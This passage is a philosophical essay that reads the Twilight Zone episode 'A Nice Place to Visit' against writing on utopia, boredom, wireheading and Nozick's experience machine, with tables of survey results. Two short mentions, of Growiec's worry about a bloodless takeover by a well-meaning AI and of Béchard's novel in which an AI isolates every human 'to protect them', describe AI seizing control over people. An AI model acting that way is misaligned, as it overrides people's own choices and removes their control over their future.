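Alexander's main complaint is that Bostrom put several short stories into the book and set none of them in a deep utopia. Alexander isn't sure he could write one in which the characters' lives looked happy and meaningful from outside. Bostrom's answer, in an interview with Big Think, is that war, murder and tragedy make good stories, but few people would want to spend eternity in them, and the best future to live in may be dull to watch. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the inhabitants would be bored too. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests that even grand self-imposed challenges, such as settling a new planet and rebuilding civilization from scratch, might eventually stop seeming worthwhile.

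### Life after superintelligence

Some recent writers think such a world is a practical possibility because they expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in all essential respects. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes the common reply to worries about automation that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Rocky's afterlife is all leisure, but it lacks even the goods he got from stealing, which took some nerve. He and Pip discuss a bank robbery, which would in effect have returned him to his old work.

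Jakub Growiec's *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026) is more concerned with control than with effort. Growiec, an economist, argues that people generally try to maximize control over their surroundings, so humanity would refuse to hand over control of its future. He also has an intuitive conviction, which he says he cannot prove, that even a bloodless takeover by a well-meaning AI could turn out dystopian. His argument suggests another way to describe Rocky, as a man who gives orders all day while Pip decides how everything turns out. By that account, an honest casino might not satisfy Rocky for long if Pip still owned it. But Rocky complains about the fixed results and never asks to run the place.

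Growiec also remarks that nearly everyone tries to avoid danger, although humanity as a whole takes enormous risks. Rocky's longing for risk is less eccentric than this makes it seem, because caution makes sense only for people with something to lose, and he has had nothing to lose for a month.

The closest modern parallel to Rocky's afterlife is probably a novel by Deni Ellis Béchard. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, Béchard explains that the novel began as a thought experiment in which every human wakes up alone in a room. An AI has separated them all forever to protect them, and it builds each of them a new reality based on their desires. Rocky's hell works in much the same way, but nobody there is trying to protect him.

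### Who cites the episode

Béchard traces the idea to a 2019 question about what an AI aligned with human values might create, and doesn't credit *The Twilight Zone*. In writing on fun theory and utopia, the known references to "A Nice Place to Visit" are in comments and blog posts. Neither "High Challenge" nor *31 Laws of Fun* mentions it, and there is no evidence that Yudkowsky or Bostrom relied on it. During a discussion of heaven and hell, a reader of *31 Laws of Fun* posted a link to Wikipedia's article on the episode without comment. Elsewhere, the episode comes up mainly in religious and entertainment writing, such as Crisis Magazine's essay on Aquinas and TVLine's *The Good Place's Premise Is Eerily Similar*.

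One personal blog compares "A Nice Place to Visit" with "San Junipero", an episode of the British series *Black Mirror* in which people can live on after death in a simulated town. The blogger thinks some residents, free to do almost anything without consequences, might end up as jaded as Rocky. But they have each other for company, and they can leave by choosing to die completely. The blogger would probably accept an afterlife like this if offered one, and worries mainly that a fault in the technology might trap people there for good.

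## Would it still be hell if Rocky were altered to enjoy it?

The remedies so far mostly change the place. Pip could instead leave the casino as it is and change Rocky so that he never got tired of winning. Comparing the episode with wireheading tends to make it harder to distinguish changing the place from changing the person.

There are at least four ways to give people what they want, and each would give Rocky a different night at the roulette table.

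| Method | What changes | Rocky's night at the casino |
|---|---|---|
| Granting wishes in the world | His surroundings | The wheel stops on his number, and he knows why |
| Supplying chosen experiences of unreal events | What he perceives and believes | He seems to beat a fair wheel, and thinks he has |
| Producing pleasure directly | His feelings | He is delighted wherever the ball lands |
| Rewriting desires to fit what is on offer | What he wants | He wants rigged wins, and gets them |

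Rocky's afterlife mainly grants his wishes by changing the world around him. It also resembles a world of chosen experiences, because the gamblers and the women aren't real people, although Rocky knows this because Pip has told him. He can still get bored because nobody stimulates his brain or rewrites his desires.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If it is true, any of the other three methods could rescue Rocky, provided it left him happy enough. Under desire-satisfaction theory, the answer depends on the method. Rocky would still lack what he wanted if he wrongly believed he had beaten a fair wheel, or if he were blissful but still wanted to beat one. If his desires were rewritten, he would have everything he wanted, however strange those desires were.

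### The comment that links the episode

The episode came up in the comments on *31 Laws of Fun*, during a conversation about altering people. A commenter called grendelkhan outlined a piece of Christian fan fiction in which the saved and the damned all go into the same fiery pit, but the saved are wireheaded to be happy about it, which would be more efficient than building two places. Grendelkhan added that the reverse was also possible, with the damned made to find nice things agonizing, though the irony would be less satisfying. Another commenter, TheOtherDave, quoted this last remark and replied with a link to the episode.

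Rocky does suffer among nice things, but the match is only partial because nobody altered him. He has a wonderful first evening, and an honest casino is more or less what he wants. Someone who found all nice things agonizing would hate both.

A third commenter, polymathwannabe, said that in standard Eastern Orthodox doctrine everybody goes to heaven, but only those who love God enjoy it. This is closer to Rocky's case in one way, since the sufferers' own characters make them miserable. But heaven in that doctrine is a good place, while a rigged roulette wheel would bore most people, whatever their character.

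### Removing boredom

Another reader of the laws, masha, complained that they improve people's surroundings when they could also change people's brains. Masha wondered whether this came from a moralistic belief that pleasure has to be "meaningful". The complaint isn't quite fair, because under one law people grow more intelligent over time, but none of the laws would get rid of boredom.

*Utopic Nightmares*, a LessWrong post, proposes that if technology one day gave people nearly everything it could, they could edit out boredom or choose when to feel it. Boredom has been useful, partly because it encourages scientific progress, but further progress would then add little. The author points out that we already manage our feelings, for example by avoiding company that makes us angry. One objection is that complete control over our emotions would remove the unpredictability that excites us. The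 reply is that we could change what excites us too.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that, given an AI that shared human values, they would tell it to reconfigure their brain not to feel bored, rather than reconfigure the whole universe to suit a monkey's brain. A couple of years later, the same person wrote that they couldn't enjoy life without being useful and competing with others. Another reader quoted the old comment and asked whether they still endorsed it. The two statements are consistent only if the person would let the AI remove those needs as well.

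Pip would have to take away Rocky's anger as well as his boredom, and probably also his wish to beat somebody. Rocky breaks the pool cue in anger, and he might still be furious if he could no longer be bored.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the qualities that are most important for the future to keep. It argues that we should tire of playing one level of a video game forever, and that changing the color of the pixels wouldn't make it a new level. But we shouldn't tire of breathing, which supports everything else we do, or of thinking, which can take endlessly many forms. By this standard Rocky is right to be bored, because changing the winning number on the wheel is like changing the color of the pixels.

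Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being wouldn't need boredom to look for something better. A machine designed only to make paperclips would look for better methods as long as searching was worthwhile, then use the best one over and over. We may have evolved boredom because it made us explore, but we now value novelty for its own sake. This argument relies on people already valuing novelty, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who would be glad to stop valuing it.

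Some of Yudkowsky's readers seemed to feel that way. One suspected that the post described Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom, and said many people happily win the same way for years as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. Another contrasted people who enjoy thousands of games of *Mario Kart* with people who must have the newest *Final Fantasy*. A third saw no reason for people to avoid becoming "orgasmium", matter organized purely to feel pleasure, once they had met their obligations to others. The happy winners sound a lot like Rocky before he died, but they need real people to give them status, and *Mario Kart* players can lose, so neither example shows that people would enjoy Pip's casino.

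A reply to *Utopic Nightmares* defends boredom with a toy model. An agent tries to increase V, the number of different futures it can still reach. Its reward is R = ΔV + c, where ΔV is the latest change in V and c is a constant. When V stops changing, the agent feels only c. Humans seem to have a negative c, because we suffer when nothing changes, and this suffering can push us out of a rut even if we lose something at first. A positive c would keep the agent in permanent bliss without giving it any more futures to choose from, so an altered Rocky would be happy but still unable to leave.

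The model gives people who value their options a reason to keep boredom. But it assumes that options matter more than feelings, which a supporter of editing would deny. If feelings are what matter, raising c is a real improvement.

Readers of Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia* had a similar argument. One said that purposelessness is only a feeling, so engineers could design future minds without it. Another replied that this would produce Nietzsche's last man, a figure in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* who is content with comfort and claims to have invented happiness. A defender of the first position thought that a life with more meaning than we can now imagine sounded more like the overman, Nietzsche's ideal of someone who surpasses humanity as it is. The critic answered that Nietzsche would have despised wireheading.

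He probably would have, but that doesn't show it would be bad for anyone. Nietzsche's last man is more useful for describing an altered Rocky, who would rake in chips forever and want nothing else. The episode's Rocky is greedy and crude, but at least he wants a chance to lose.

### Peer and his table legs

The science fiction novel *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) describes a character who has tried this kind of alteration. Peer, a digital copy of a man, spends his days carving table legs. He has 162,329 of them in a warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. His exoself, a program that can alter his mind from outside, gives him a new vocation at random intervals. He has already spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, contributed to group theory, a branch of mathematics, and written over three hundred comic operas, which puppets performed for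 an audience of puppets.

Peer is therefore in much the same position as Rocky, with endless time and artificial company, but he is happy. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* calls the passage utterly horrifying. Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones, and if he can make himself love carving them, he might as well make himself love tic-tac-toe.

Yudkowsky also takes the table legs to mean that Peer has run out of better things to do, and argues that this needn't happen to anyone. Learning uses up some fun, since nobody can have the same insight twice, but it also brings harder problems within reach. Solving a Rubik's Cube makes it easier to invent group theory. One reader replied that Peer hadn't run out of anything, and that the exoself had happened to pick table legs after several harder subjects. That reading fits the quoted passage well, and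 it would make Peer's life quite varied over the centuries. Another reader defended the pleasure of making things, whether or not it teaches us anything.

Peer also has some advantages over an altered Rocky. He does the carving himself, while Rocky's pool shots go in automatically. According to Yudkowsky, Peer modified himself to enjoy the work, whereas Rocky is a prisoner and Pip is in effect his jailer.

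Someone altered this way may not remain the same person, though. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, describes how Peer comes to see himself as an endless series of people connected only by faint memories. He eventually stops pretending that one real person survives all the changes. Farnell suggests that this may be death rather than self-transformation. Williams similarly worried about immortals whose new desires have too little to do with their old ones. If Pip removed Rocky's wish to win fairly, the happy man in the apartment might not be Rocky in any sense that Rocky would care about.

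Rocky can supposedly have anything he wants, but he never asks Pip to make him enjoy the place. If Pip agreed, Rocky's punishment would be over as far as he could tell. If Pip refused, Rocky would finally have found something he couldn't get.

### The experience machine

Pip could also leave Rocky's desires alone and hide the truth from him. Rocky would then believe he was beating real gamblers at honest games and charming real women. If he never found out, would anything be wrong with his life?

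The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a test for this question by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In the 1989 version, the user enters for life and forgets having done so. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

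Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out Nozick's argument in three steps:

1. Entering the machine would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, it would be best.
3. So hedonism is false.

Nozick expects readers to find the first step obvious when they imagine the choice, and he doesn't argue for it. For a long time most philosophers did find it obvious, and many thought the argument decisively refuted hedonism.

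Later critics suspected that people refuse the machine because they prefer to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call such an irrational preference status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives the example of students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. About half should have preferred the other gift, but only about 10% swapped.

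The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing the choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all their lives, and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

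In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the choice. One was Nozick's version from 1974. In another, students decided whether a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine should enter for good. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers surveyed American adults online about a machine with no real people in it. The table gives De Brigard's results for the reversed choices and Weijers's for the rest.

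| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, no details about real life | 24 | 46% |
| Reversed, real life is in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Reversed, real life is as a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Nozick's 1974 version | 79 | 16% |
| A stranger already half in a machine | 77 | 55% |
| A machine with no real people | 140 | 42% |
| The same, but family and friends have all entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |

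The Monaco result is the most revealing of De Brigard's three. Half the students chose to stay, even though people who care about reality have a reason to leave for Monaco, and so do people who care only about pleasure if they expect to enjoy life there. But there were only 24 students, so the margin of error is about twenty percentage points either way. The prison result looks more dramatic but shows less, because people can value reality and still not want to spend their lives in prison.

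The share of people choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points from Nozick's version to the stranger version. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to having the stranger already spend half his time in a machine. Status quo bias therefore seems to matter but probably doesn't explain the whole change. Weijers concludes that the stranger version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard now mentions risk aversion as well as status quo bias.

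Bramble has a good reply to the bias explanation. Nozick's first step is about what would be best for a person, so it could be true even if people refuse the machine for bad reasons. But the 2018 survey asked people what would be best for themselves, leaving aside effects on others, and 42% still chose the machine. The majority agreed with Nozick, but a premise that so many people reject is a weak basis for a decisive refutation.

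The philosopher Basil Smith raised another problem with De Brigard's experiment. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the students knew, so they may have stayed for the sake of those relationships. The final row of the table supports this, because participants in that version would lose contact with their real friends and family whatever they chose, and about two-thirds preferred a machine with convincing imitations. Much of what people value about reality may be the particular people in it. Rocky also asks for his old friends, but Pip doesn't even offer him imitations.

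People may also find a pill easier to accept than a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which 29% of participants accepted an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would make them feel much better without changing how they perceived the world. If people feel the same way about Rocky's case, they might object less to a pill that made him enjoy the rigged casino than to a deception that made him think it was honest.

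The episode can't settle the dispute over hedonism, because Rocky knows that the people around him are unreal, whereas the user of Nozick's experience machine doesn't. *Contact with reality*, a LessWrong essay on experience machines, treats being alone and being wrong about one's world as separate conditions. Rocky is alone except for Pip, but he isn't wrong about that. A hedonist can say that knowing this makes Rocky miserable, and Nozick can say that it makes Rocky miserable because real people matter to him. Both explanations fit the story, although Rocky doesn't seem very upset when Pip first tells him.

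A better test would compare two men with identical experiences, one among real people and the other among props, neither of whom ever learns which life he has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Richard Rowland asked people to make a similar comparison in 2017, more than 90% said a stranger should choose the real life. But the survey didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.
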